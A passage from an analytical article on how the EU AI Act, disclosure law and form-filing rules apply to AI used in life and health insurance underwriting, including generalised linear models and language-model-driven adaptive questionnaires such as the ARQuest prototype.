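Providers can exempt a listed system if it has little influence on the decision. The Act allows this for narrow procedural tasks, for improving work a person has already finished, for spotting unusual patterns in past decisions, and for preparatory tasks. But a system can never be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or finances. A model that predicts an applicant's claims from her medical history profiles her in this sense. The actuaries' association would like wider exemptions but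 accepts that individual pricing models plausibly count as profiling.

A tool that files incoming medical records into folders could still qualify for the exemption. But if its output is used to calculate a risk score, the Commission treats the connected tools as one system, and the exemption does not apply if their combined output materially influences the decision. A language model that only copies blood pressure readings into a mortality model would probably be part of a high-risk system.

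The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have done so yet.

### Is a generalised linear model AI?

Whether the Act covers generalised linear models (GLMs) matters more to insurers than any other question about its scope, because GLMs are the standard tool for pricing insurance. If the Act doesn't cover them, it leaves out much of the pricing that point 5(c) seems to describe.

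The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Fitting a GLM to past claims to predict future ones seems to count as inference, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, which are simple kinds of GLM, because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". The European actuaries read this as excluding GLMs in general, but the German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), finds "considerable scope for interpretation" in the guidelines.

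EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, proposed that legislators settle the matter by adding an exception to point 5(c) in its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026), dated 13 April. *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act* (Faccendini, Tenaglia, Simionato and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the wording, which would exclude systems "relying solely on generalised linear models" or on generalised additive models (GAMs), as long as they are "under human supervision". A GAM works like a GLM but can use a curve where a GLM uses a single multiplier, so the effect of age, for example, can rise slowly at 40 and steeply at 70.

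EIOPA argued that generalised linear models (GLMs) are transparent by nature and do not pose the risks that justify the Act's extra controls. According to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026), EIOPA added that insurers have used GLMs since the 1980s and that the models aren't autonomous. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA's call to clarify the application* (2026) argues that a GLM changes only when a person recalibrates it, that statisticians can check and challenge its results by established methods, and that insurance law already requires insurers to govern their models. It also argues that treating GLMs as high-risk would take supervisors' time away from poorly understood models.

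However, a fully transparent formula can still discriminate. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, anyone could read the extra 68 for manual work in a GLM's formula. Finding out that 48 of the 68 is a surcharge for belonging to group B would require data on group membership and a test designed to detect such a surcharge.

The actuaries warn of the same danger in their July reply to the Commission, saying that using postcodes and similar data for risk scores can produce indirect discrimination even if the insurer uses no sensitive data. They suggest that insurers could have to justify such variables and monitor them for bias. The high-risk rules would require much of that monitoring, but the exception would remove the requirement for postcodes used in a GLM to set prices.

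Which models count as high-risk depends largely on why the legislature put insurance on the list. The actuaries' association maintains that the legislature designed the high-risk class for opaque and autonomous systems. But according to the Commission's draft, the Act's preamble justifies point 5(c) by the harm that badly designed systems can do, including financial exclusion and discrimination, both of which a GLM can cause.

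Autonomy is also a poor way to distinguish GLMs from machine-learned pricing models. People train and update most machine-learned models too, and both kinds can price thousands of applications without human review once they are running. EIOPA's condition of "human supervision" would help only if it required someone to review individual decisions. If a yearly check by an actuary were enough, a GLM that automatically refused applicants could still meet the condition.

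The word "solely" also creates a practical problem. An insurer could use a machine-learned model to sort postcodes into twenty groups and then use a GLM to price each group. The GLM's formula would be short and readable, but the complexity would be in how the first model formed the groups. In its July reply, the actuaries' association asks the Commission to accept that using AI at an earlier stage doesn't automatically make the whole process high-risk. The Commission's rule on connected tools suggests the opposite.

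GLMs are usually less dangerous, as supporters of the exception say. In Mahajan, Agarwal and Gupta's provisional study of European insurers, the GLM's largest gap between groups was about a third of the machine-learned model's. A surcharge is also much easier to remove from a GLM once it is found. These are good reasons to ask for less documentation of a GLM, but weak reasons to drop the bias checks and even weaker reasons to drop an applicant's right to an explanation, which the exception would also remove.

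Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the amending regulation on 7 May, apparently without the exception, since the actuaries were still asking for it in July. On 10 July EIOPA tried again, this time with the Commission, in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The Commission could state in its final guidelines that ordinary GLMs aren't AI systems, or it could narrow Annex III by a delegated act. Before adopting a delegated act, it would have to find that the models no longer pose a significant risk and that removing them from the annex doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

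### EIOPA's opinion on other models

A model outside the high-risk class is still subject to ordinary insurance law. In August 2025 EIOPA issued an opinion to national supervisors on how that law applies to AI. Funds Europe lists the opinion's principles as data governance, record-keeping, fairness, cybersecurity, explainability and human oversight. The opinion excludes high-risk systems and creates no new legal requirements. It covers a health insurer's claims model, so supervisors should expect the insurer to keep records and be able to explain a result, but it gives patients no new rights.

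Under EIOPA's proposed exception for GLMs, a life insurer's GLM would remain an AI system and the opinion would cover it. But if GLMs aren't AI systems at all, the opinion doesn't cover them either. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) noted that the opinion cites the guidelines excluding linear and logistic regression, and asked for more clarity about the boundary.

### Provider and deployer

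Suppose a vendor sells a life insurer the mortality score described earlier, which runs from 0 to 100, and a score below 30 leads to refusal. The vendor is the provider, the party that develops the system or puts its name on it. The insurer is the deployer, the party that uses it. An insurer that builds its own score is both provider and deployer and has both sets of duties.

An insurer can also become a provider without intending to. According to the European Commission, this happens if the insurer puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an insurer might license a general language model meant for office work and instruct it to assign applicants to risk classes. The insurer has then created a high-risk system and must meet the provider's obligations for it, even though it did not train the model and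 may know little about it.

A vendor can't avoid the rules just by excluding insurance pricing in its terms of service. If its advertisements show insurers using the system to price applicants, the Commission will treat pricing as an intended use.

### What the vendor must do before selling the score

The vendor has to run a risk management process for as long as the score is on the market. The vendor has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and test whether the measures work. One risk might be that the score treats people with few medical records as unhealthy, which could hurt recent immigrants. The vendor might respond by sending applicants with few records to an underwriter, and then check whether these applicants are refused less often.

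The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also suit the place where customers will use the system. If the vendor trained the score on German policies from 2005 to 2015, it would have to ask whether German mortality rates apply to Portuguese applicants and whether the data reflect current diabetes treatment.

The vendor must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take measures to prevent and correct them. The Act sets no test or threshold for this, unlike Colorado's draft, which has a limit of 5 percentage points. The duty also depends on what other EU laws prohibit. EU directives forbid direct and indirect discrimination by race and sex in insurance, but they leave age, religion and disability largely to national law, so a vendor that sells in several countries has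 to know the rules in each.

The vendor must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it for ten years afterwards. The system must log events automatically so that someone can trace which version produced a given score. The vendor must also give the insurer instructions covering the score's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. American insurers often have to negotiate for information like this.

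Systems must be designed for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override it in any particular case. The actuaries' association proposes that an actuary's formal approval of a model should count as meaningful oversight. Such approval is valuable, but the Act seems to require someone who can override the refusal of an individual applicant, which an actuary who validated the model months earlier can't do.

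Providers of most products in this class, including insurance models, then assess their own systems without an outside inspection. The provider checks its documentation and quality management, signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, adds the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. If the provider is an insurer, its existing governance under insurance law satisfies most of the quality management duty. After launch, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

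Self-assessment is a sensible way to avoid delay, since few outside bodies could judge a mortality model. But the vendor chooses the measures of bias, decides what result is acceptable and certifies that it has met its own standard. The first outsider to read the vendor's file may be a supervisor who asks for it later.

### Article 4a and the data needed to find bias

Testing a score for racial bias requires data on race, one of the special categories that the GDPR restricts. The original AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems.

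A company may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It may not pass the data to others, and it must limit who can see them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The article permits a company to use sensitive data, but the company still has to obtain it. Most European insurers have never asked customers about ethnicity, and applicants may not want to tell them. The American method of estimating race relies on census tables of surnames, and most European countries publish nothing comparable. Sex and age are easier, because they are not special categories and insurers already record them.

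Some of the conditions are hard to apply to insurance. To charge discrimination-free prices, an insurer would need group data on past customers every time it recalculated them, and it's unclear how that fits with deleting the data once it has corrected the bias. The ban on sharing could also rule out the trusted third party that Xin and colleagues suggested to hold data on race. And when an insurer uses a vendor's model, neither may be able to run the full test alone, because the vendor seldom has the applicants' data and the insurer seldom has the model.

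### What the insurer must do when it uses the score

The insurer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, tell the vendor and the authorities about serious incidents, and keep the logs for at least six months. A refused applicant might complain well after that, so a careful insurer would keep the logs longer.

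Article 26(11) requires the insurer to tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The notice can be one sentence and need not name the vendor, list the data or describe the logic, although the GDPR may separately require some of that. The duty also applies when a human underwriter decides with the system's help, a case that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover.

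Before first using the system, the insurer must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies and private providers of public services, and also on deployers of the systems in points 5(b) and 5(c), which cover credit scoring and life and health insurance. Most other private companies are exempt. The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the insurer will use the system, and how long and how often
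- the kinds of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the insurer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

In the assessment for our mortality score, the insurer might write that it expects 30,000 applications a year, that people with thin medical files could be wrongly refused, and that an underwriter who is allowed to override the score will review every score below 30. The insurer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case and build on the data protection assessment the GDPR already requires. It must send the results to the authority, using a questionnaire for which the Commission has published a draft template. It doesn't have to publish anything or consult the people affected.

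*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards". Companies may also struggle to carry it out well. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed people who build and use AI in high-risk areas and found that many do not know how to systematically assess risks to rights.

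*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note from the Commission's research department, sets out one possible method. It is meant for researchers seeking EU funding and is not official guidance on the AI Act. The note is dated May 2026 but drew attention only in the autumn, when *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) described it. The assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed and how hard the damage would be to repair.

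Under this method, the assessor may not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. If an insurer rated its score as low-risk for privacy and consumer protection but very high for non-discrimination, an average would make the system look moderately safe. Separate ratings keep the worst one visible. The note's annex gives life and health insurance pricing as an example of AI that can affect consumers' rights. The note also says that assessments under the GDPR tend to view every right through data protection, so an insurer that just renamed its existing assessment would probably miss the discrimination problem.

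The insurer still has to make the judgements itself. A rating of "medium" for the likelihood of discrimination means little if nobody has tested the score on real applicants, and Article 27 doesn't specifically require such a test.

### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making process and the "main elements" of the decision.

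A refusal of life cover would normally qualify. A slightly higher premium might not, so an applicant who narrowly misses the best class may have no right to a reason, just as under the NAIC's 1981 model act.

The right adds most where a human underwriter made the decision. Suppose our 42-year-old scores 24, and an underwriter refuses her after a review thorough enough to take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 86, the insurer would have to tell her that the score sent her file to the underwriter, and that the main element of the decision was a prescription for a heart failure drug. If she has never taken the drug, she would then know to dispute the prescription record.

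Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If software alone refused an applicant, she would normally rely on the GDPR instead. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling sets out what an explanation under the GDPR must contain, but no court has decided whether the same standard applies to Article 86. The wording of Article 86 suggests a slightly different standard, since an account of the "main elements" of a decision includes what the underwriter thought as well as what the software calculated. The insurer will need the vendor's help with the explanation, and the Act requires the vendor's instructions to cover, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output.

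If a GLM isn't an AI system, or if EIOPA's exception becomes law, an applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86 when an underwriter refuses her because of a GLM's prediction. She needs a reason as much as she would if the insurer had used another model, and GLMs are among the easiest models to explain.

### Older systems and enforcement

The Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Paragraph 449 of the Commission's draft puts the cut-off at 2 August 2026, the original date, but paragraph 328 ties it to the date on which the high-risk rules apply, now 2 December 2027. The later date fits the postponement better. Under the earlier one, a system launched in 2027 would have to meet the rules as soon as they apply, while one launched in July 2026 might never have to.

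An insurer that starts using a score in November 2027 and never changes it may therefore have none of these duties, including the duty to explain under Article 86. The GDPR and the laws against discrimination still apply. It's unclear how much an insurer can update a model before the change becomes significant. Loading a new mortality table probably doesn't count, but replacing a GLM with a machine-learned model surely does. The retraining that most models need every year or two falls between these two cases.

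The exemption saves insurers the cost of documenting models they built years ago, but it also discourages them from improving those models. A model that still applies old standards to diabetes is exempt as long as nobody redesigns it, and correcting it could make it subject to the whole Act.

By default, each country's financial supervisor will enforce the Act against insurers. A company that breaches the main duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For deployers, these fines cover breaches of Article 26 but not of Articles 27 and 86, so the penalty for skipping a rights assessment or ignoring a request for an explanation depends on national law.

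## When a language model chooses the questions

The laws described so far mostly govern how an insurer uses an applicant's answers, rather than which questions it asks. In an adaptive questionnaire, later questions depend on earlier answers or on other data about the applicant. Simple versions are old and follow rules written by someone at the insurer. For example, if an applicant ticks "yes" to diabetes, the form asks which type. A language model can choose the next question without such a rule, so two people applying for the same policy may see quite different forms.

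### How ARQuest works

Silva, Teixeira and Lima (2026), in *AI in Insurance*, describe ARQuest, a life insurance prototype they built at the consultancy Deloitte and the University of Porto for an industry partner's mobile app. The applicant enters a few personal details, such as her age and where she lives, and can also share health records, fitness data and Instagram posts.

The software looks up 53 health indicators for her municipality in a public Portuguese atlas. These cover subjects from illness and health care to education and security. The software converts each figure into a label, such as "very low" or "very high", so that the language model doesn't have to interpret the number. An image model captions each photo, which might reveal a risky hobby.

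A GPT model then predicts some of the applicant's answers. For the question "Have you been diagnosed with diabetes?", it receives the parts of her data that look relevant, picks one of three answers (type 1, type 2 or no) and adds a brief explanation. The system can use the probability the model assigned to that answer as a measure of its confidence. The applicant may review and correct the predictions.

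Next, the model picks more risk factors one at a time from a fixed list, and the app shows her the multiple-choice question for each. Its instructions are to stop when no remaining factor seems both important and likely to produce a risky answer.

A fixed formula then adds up points. The score starts at zero and can only rise, with extra points for some combinations of answers. The language model determines which answers the formula receives, but it doesn't set the points. Suppose smoking adds 30 points and a parent's early heart attack adds 20 (invented figures). A smoker whose father had a heart attack at 45 should score 50. If the model's questions never cover her parents' health, she scores 30, the same as a smoker with healthy parents.

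### What the shorter forms missed

Silva and colleagues first tested the system on 85 synthetic applicants. They generated health records, matched the applicants to Portugal's population by age, sex and place, and gave them jobs and photo captions. For each applicant, they stored an answer to every question on the list and added up the points to get a "true" risk. Each applicant then went through two adaptive forms and a standard form with ten questions each on habits, family history and health.

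| | Standard form | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 30 | 9 | 15 |
| Mean error in the risk score | 36 | 70 | 60 |
| Correlation with assigned risk | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Some of the extra error comes from the scoring method. The true score counts every question on the list, and answers can only add points, so a form with fewer questions will usually score people too low. The correlations are more informative, because a form that missed the same number of points for everyone would still rank applicants perfectly. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in assigned risk that each score accounts for, which is about 81% for the standard form, 49% for GPT-4.1 and 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

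Silva and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to a lack of questions about family history. The stopping rule may help explain this. A parent's illness leaves little trace in the applicant's own records or photos, so the model has little basis for predicting a risky answer. But an insurer needs to ask about exactly the facts it can't find elsewhere.

The experiment could easily have included a fixed form of the 15 most useful questions for comparison, but it didn't. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost accuracy came from asking fewer questions and how much from letting a model choose them. A good short form might have been more accurate than both adaptive versions.

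The synthetic answers may also have been easier to predict than real ones. For example, the researchers made a family history of diabetes more likely if the applicant's own record mentioned diabetes and the disease was common in her municipality. The model was given the same kinds of data, so the test partly measured whether it could recover the researchers' assumptions. However, both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the improvement from one to the other suggests that a current model would choose better questions.

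Ten real people then tried both forms, half starting with each. Seven preferred the adaptive one, and most found it less tedious. Answers to the standard form again revealed more risk factors and led to higher scores, but nobody knew these people's true risk, so the scores can't show which form was more accurate. The researchers did not compare errors or numbers of questions between protected groups, so we don't know whether this system questions some groups more closely than others.

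### Life insurance quotes inside ChatGPT

The insurers that already offer life insurance quotes through a chatbot seem to use the language model for much less. Ethos (2026), an American company, launched an app inside ChatGPT in May that gives a monthly estimate after five questions. Coverager's *Ethos launches ChatGPT app* lists the subjects as gender, age, zip code, nicotine use and general health. Users can explore cover of up to $3 million, but must answer some health questions on the company's own site to get a final rate.

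Aviva (2026), a British insurer, followed in June with a life insurance app in ChatGPT. A customer enters her details and gets an initial quote. The app then transfers her details to Aviva's website, where she completes the application and buys the policy. Aviva had launched a similar app for home insurance in April.

Both companies describe a chat that collects details and shows a price. Neither describes a model that chooses the underwriting questions or decides whether to accept someone. In *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*, Lehtmets (2026) considers the new place of sale more important than the AI. He argues that rules written for websites and call centres do not clearly settle whether a chatbot that guides someone through a life product is giving information or advice.

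A model that only collects details can still make an expensive mistake. Suppose a customer types "I gave up last spring, apart from at parties", and the model records her as a non-smoker. The insurer's site shows her the completed field, but she doesn't notice the mistake and buys the policy at the non-smoker's price. If she dies three years later, someone has to bear the cost of that mistake.

### Who pays when nobody asked

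British consumers once had to volunteer anything that mattered to the insurer, whether or not it asked. The *Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012* replaced this with a duty to take reasonable care not to make a misrepresentation. The new duty took effect on 6 April 2013, according to a summary of the same name by the law firm Stevens & Bolton. If an insurer never asks about a parent's heart attack, the applicant has no duty to mention it, and the insurer must pay the claim in full. The insurer would therefore bear any loss caused by the gap in ARQuest's questions, though its other customers would eventually share that loss if it raised prices to cover it.

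When the insurer did ask a question, a court considers how clear and specific it was. "Any heart trouble in your background?" could refer to the applicant or her family, so she might reasonably answer "no" despite her father's heart attack. The court must also consider anything the insurer knew, or should have known, about that particular applicant. New Zealand's 2024 law has a similar test, and MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Contracts of Insurance Act 2024* gives limited English as an example of what an insurer might know. An insurer whose chatbot had been talking to an applicant in Portuguese would struggle to claim it didn't know she might misread an English form.

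If the applicant was careless, the British remedy depends on what the insurer would have done with the right answer. Suppose she has £200,000 of cover for £40 a month, and would have paid £50 if she had mentioned her father. The insurer pays 40/50 of the claim, or £160,000. If it would have refused to cover her, it can cancel the policy and reject the claim, but must return her premiums. If she lied, it can reject the claim and normally keep the premiums.

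The insurer has to prove that the right answer would have changed its decision and, if it alleges a lie, that the applicant knew her answer was untrue or didn't care whether it was true. The Act presumes that she knew a subject was relevant if the question was clear and specific. A vague question therefore weakens the insurer's case, because it makes her mistake look more reasonable and removes that presumption. The insurer can't use its terms and conditions to give her less protection.

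Under section 19 of Germany's *Insurance Contract Act 2008*, an applicant must disclose the relevant facts she knows if the insurer has asked about them in "text form", meaning readable text on a durable medium such as paper or email. Displaying the questions on an agent's laptop is not enough if the applicant gets nothing to keep. A chat that disappears when she closes the window would probably fail for the same reason, as would a spoken conversation with a voice assistant. An emailed copy of the questions would solve the problem if she received it in time to read it before committing herself.

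An insurer that hasn't asked properly loses its rights under section 19, even if the applicant knew about the illness. To keep those rights, it must also have warned the applicant in a separate notice about the consequences of a wrong answer. Section 22 separately preserves the insurer's right to cancel for fraud, but it is harder to say whether the insurer can use that right when it asked no specific question in text form. Melzer (2014) discusses this problem in *Keine Arglistanfechtung ohne Fragen in Textform*.

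German law also bars an insurer from using its section 19 remedies if it already knew the undisclosed fact or knew that the answer was wrong. If a woman gives a system like ARQuest a health record that lists diabetes and then answers "no" to the diabetes question, her family could argue that the insurer knew. It seems unsettled whether a company knows something that only its software has read. German courts also expect an insurer to follow up on missing or obviously inconsistent answers, unless the applicant was fraudulent. An insurer that collects more data may therefore find it harder to reject a claim later.

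American life insurance law relies more on a deadline. Most states require an incontestability clause, which generally stops the insurer from challenging the application once the policy has been in force for two years during the insured person's lifetime. Some states make an exception for fraud. Before then, the insurer can usually cancel the policy if an answer was false and the truth would have changed its decision, and in many states even an honest mistake is enough. Applicants generally don't have to volunteer facts the form doesn't ask about, and courts tend to read ambiguous questions against the insurer that wrote them.

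Because of the deadline, what an American applicant's family receives depends on when she dies. If a chatbot wrongly records her as a non-smoker and she dies in the third year of the policy, her family will probably get the full amount. If she dies in the first year, they may get only a refund of the premiums, whereas a British insurer would usually have to pay part of the claim.

### Answers the applicant did not write

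An answer on a form normally counts as the applicant's own, but this becomes doubtful when software has filled in the answer. It also matters where the software got the answer.

At Aviva, the customer types her details into the chat. Under the 2012 Act, failing to comply with an insurer's request to "confirm or amend particulars previously given" can be a misrepresentation. A request on a website to check the details she entered, displayed on the screen, fits this description well. If she skips the check and a mistake remains, she may lose part of her claim, though a court would consider how clear the request was.

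ARQuest's predictions are different because they come from a model, not a person. If the app shows "No family history of diabetes" and the applicant presses "confirm", she has probably adopted the statement as her own. If the app only invites her to look through the predictions and she doesn't change that one, the provision may for that reason not apply. A court might still treat the form she submitted as her statement. It would then have to decide how much care to expect from an applicant the app had encouraged to let software answer for her.

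Under German law, an agent who fills in the insurer's questionnaire and presses the applicant to sign it without giving her time to read it hasn't properly asked her the questions. An app that filled in ten answers and placed a large "continue" button beneath them would be open to the same objection.

If she uses an intermediary, it also matters whom it represents. Under the 2012 Act, an intermediary that collects information from a consumer acts for the insurer if the insurer expressly authorised it to collect that information as its agent. In most other cases, the law presumes that it acts for the consumer unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. The Act was written for people and companies, so the software would not be the agent, but the company running it might be. If an insurer's own app misrecords an answer, the mistake therefore seems to be the insurer's, whereas a customer who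 tells her personal AI assistant to fill in the form is more likely to bear the risk of an error herself.

ARQuest also compares the predictions with the applicant's corrections. Silva and colleagues suggest that frequent large differences mean either that the model performed badly or that the applicant intentionally misled the insurer. But a person who corrects a wrong guess is doing what disclosure law requires. In the test with synthetic applicants, the software always gave the stored true answers, so any such differences would have been model errors, and the experiment can't show how well the comparison detects lying. An insurer that treated these differences as evidence of dishonesty would discourage applicants from making corrections.

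A safer design would leave each answer blank and hide the prediction until the applicant has answered. The insurer could still see where her answers differed from the predictions, and the answers would clearly be her own. But she would have to answer every question herself, so prediction would save less time than intended.

### Filing the questions with a regulator

American regulators also review life insurance application forms before insurers use them. Many insurers file their forms through the Interstate Insurance Compact, an agreement that lets them get one approval for all member states. The Compact's *Individual Life Insurance Application Standards* (2014) cover paper, telephone and electronic applications.

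An insurer has to file every question that an applicant may have to answer, including drop-down menus, scripts and any follow-up that a "yes" triggers. For an electronic form, it must also supply a sample that displays those follow-ups. It can't mark underwriting questions as variable so that it can change them later, because that option is limited to items like its address, the name of the plan and acknowledgements that the applicant has received certain documents.

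The standards also restrict the wording:

- each question must be a single, direct one
- open-ended questions are not allowed
- the applicant must not have to diagnose a medical condition, which rules out "Are you in good health"
- the text must score at least 50 on a standard test of reading ease

A model that writes its own questions can't meet these rules, because the insurer has no text to file before the conversation. Even friendly rewording is risky. If the approved question is whether a doctor has diagnosed or treated the applicant for a heart disorder, and the chatbot asks "How's your heart?", it has replaced a direct question with an open-ended one that leaves the applicant to diagnose herself. A broad question about general health may be acceptable for a rough estimate like the one Ethos offers, since the standards apply to insurance application forms.

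ARQuest's fixed list would be much easier to file, because an insurer could submit all the questions in advance and let the model choose among them. The Compact accepts some choice in a standard application form from ACORD, which sets data standards for the industry. Insurance Thought Leadership's *New Standard Life Insurance Application Simplifies Process* describes the form's bracketed questions, which an insurer can include or leave out, and its follow-ups, which depend on earlier answers. Insurers can omit or customise questions without losing the benefit of the earlier filing, according to ACORD's *Form pre-cleared by the Interstate Insurance Compact for use across 47 jurisdictions*.

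But there the insurer chooses the questions once for all applicants. A language model would choose them for each person, partly from data outside the form, and might choose differently if it ran again. The standards were written for follow-ups triggered by an answer and don't clearly cover questions chosen this way. But they require the insurer to describe any "innovative or unique features", so it would at least have to tell the reviewers how the selection works.

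An insurer could reduce the difficulty by asking everyone a fixed core of questions and letting the model only add to them. Including family history in the core would repair ARQuest's main weakness, and having a core would make it easier to explain to a regulator what every applicant will see. But the form would be longer, and an insurer that wanted nine questions might lose interest.

EU law generally prevents member states from requiring insurers to get application forms approved in advance, so European regulators mostly deal with a bad question after an applicant has been asked it. Some questions are still illegal, such as a German life insurer asking about past genetic tests for cover of €300,000 or less. A chatbot that writes its own questions could ask that by accident. It could also ask an Australian applicant for her complete medical record, which can be an offence under the new ban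 on genetic discrimination, even without intent. If the questions come from a fixed list instead, a lawyer can check each of them once.

### What the insurer needs to keep

A British insurer that wants to reduce a claim has to show what it asked. With a printed form, it can produce a blank copy from that year. With a language model, no blank copy exists, and running the software again may produce different questions. A claim on a twenty-year policy may also arrive long after the vendor has withdrawn the model. The only reliable evidence is a record made at the time of the application, which should include:

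- the exact wording of each question, its answer options and the language it appeared in
- any predicted answer the applicant saw, and whether she changed it
- the questions the model skipped, and the data it had when it stopped
- the version of the model and the instructions it was following

A summary of the chat is not enough, because a record that contains only "Smoker: no" does not show whether the app asked about the past year, the applicant's whole life or only cigarettes. The same problem arises when the chat takes place on another company's platform and only the completed fields reach the insurer. A simple solution would be for the insurer to ask the important questions again on its own site, in fixed wording.

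Applicants need the record too. Many American states let a life insurer rely on the statements in an application only if it attached a copy of the application to the policy. The Insurance Compact also lets an application include an agreement that the insurer has received only the information stated in it. If a woman told a chatbot about her sleep apnoea and the software left it off the form, the insurer could then treat her as never having mentioned it. With the transcript, she could at least show what she told the chatbot. German policyholders can at any time demand copies of the declarations they made in relation to the contract.

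The AI Act requires insurers to keep a high-risk system's logs for six months, which is far too short for this purpose. In Germany, the insurer's rights under section 19 normally last five years from the start of the contract, or ten if the applicant acted intentionally or fraudulently. Section 21 still lets the insurer act later on a claim that arose within that period. Britain's 2012 Act sets no comparable cut-off. Data protection law limits how long a company may keep health data, but the need to settle a future claim is a good reason to keep the questions and answers for the life of the policy. It is a weaker reason to keep every Instagram caption, especially if the caption did not affect what the app asked.

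### Whether choosing questions is risk assessment

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to an adaptive questionnaire only if choosing the questions counts as "risk assessment", the evaluation of a person's risk profile. The European Commission interprets the category to cover every step that leads to a policy or a refusal. Its draft guidelines give no example of a system that chooses an applicant's questions, but the Commission notes that its examples are not exhaustive.

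The nearest examples come from other services and suggest different answers. In lending, the Commission leaves out a system that explains the terms on a credit application or tells the applicant how an answer might affect her chances, if the system takes no part in the scoring. In public health care, the Commission includes a system that assesses applications to determine which need in-depth examination, even if an official decides whether to refer them.

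ARQuest is much closer to the second. Its model predicts an applicant's health and habits from her personal data, selects the questions most likely to reveal a risk, and stops when it predicts that further questions will reveal no more. This process evaluates her risk profile, even though a simple sum produces the final score. An unasked question counts as zero, so the choice of questions directly affects the score, which weakens any argument by an insurer that the model only gathers information for the formula. Silva and colleagues themselves describe insurance apps as inherently high-risk under the Act.

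A chatbot that reads out a fixed list of questions and copies the answers into a form has a better case for staying outside the high-risk category. That case would be much weaker if the chatbot decided which applicants could skip the questions about their hearts. The system that calculates the price may be high-risk either way.

### When a chatbot must identify itself

Article 50 of the AI Act applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances.

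Someone who opens ChatGPT to get a quote hardly needs to be told that they are dealing with an AI, but an applicant does when "Anna from our life team" asks about their health in a chat window on an insurer's website, or when they hear a realistic voice on the telephone. If the insurer is the chatbot's provider, it must make sure the notice appears.

A form like ARQuest's is harder to classify. The model uses the applicant's answers to choose the next question, so it arguably interacts with her directly, but this isn't obvious to her because the multiple-choice questions look like any others. A cautious insurer would tell her, but the notice "You are interacting with an AI system" would satisfy the article without revealing that the model had inferred some of her answers or used her photos to decide what to ask. To learn that, she would have to rely on the GDPR's rules on what companies must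 tell people about the use of their data.

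## Applying discrimination and explanation duties to a language model's questions

### One applicant, step by step

Marta, a hypothetical 45-year-old translator in Lisbon, applies for €150,000 of life cover through an app that works much like ARQuest. The insurer refuses anyone who scores more than 40 points.

Few life insurers have gone this far. Michael Niemerg of the actuarial firm Milliman says in InsuranceNewsNet's *AI and life insurance* that insurers are "still very much experimenting" with AI in underwriting.

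**Gathering data.** Marta links her pharmacy record and her photos. Under the GDPR, the insurer must tell her what it will collect and why, and it needs her explicit consent or a suitable law before it uses her health data. It may collect only what it needs, and it would find it hard to justify collecting a photo of her church choir. An American insurer would more likely buy her prescription history from a consumer reporting agency, and federal law would require it to notify her only after an adverse decision.

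**Predicting answers.** The record lists metformin, which is mainly a diabetes drug, so the model predicts that Marta has type 2 diabetes, but her doctor prescribed it for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition. The prediction is health data about her even though it is wrong, and the GDPR lets her have inaccurate data corrected. She changes the answer to "no". In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would let her dispute the pharmacy entry, but that wouldn't help because only the inference from it is wrong.

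**Choosing questions.** Marta's metformin prescription is still in her file, so the app asks her about kidney disease, a common complication of diabetes. She reports mildly reduced kidney function. Another applicant, Rui, has the same kidney function but takes no metformin, so the app never asks him. The non-discrimination duty applies at this step because only women take metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so among people without diabetes the app will ask more women than men about their kidneys.

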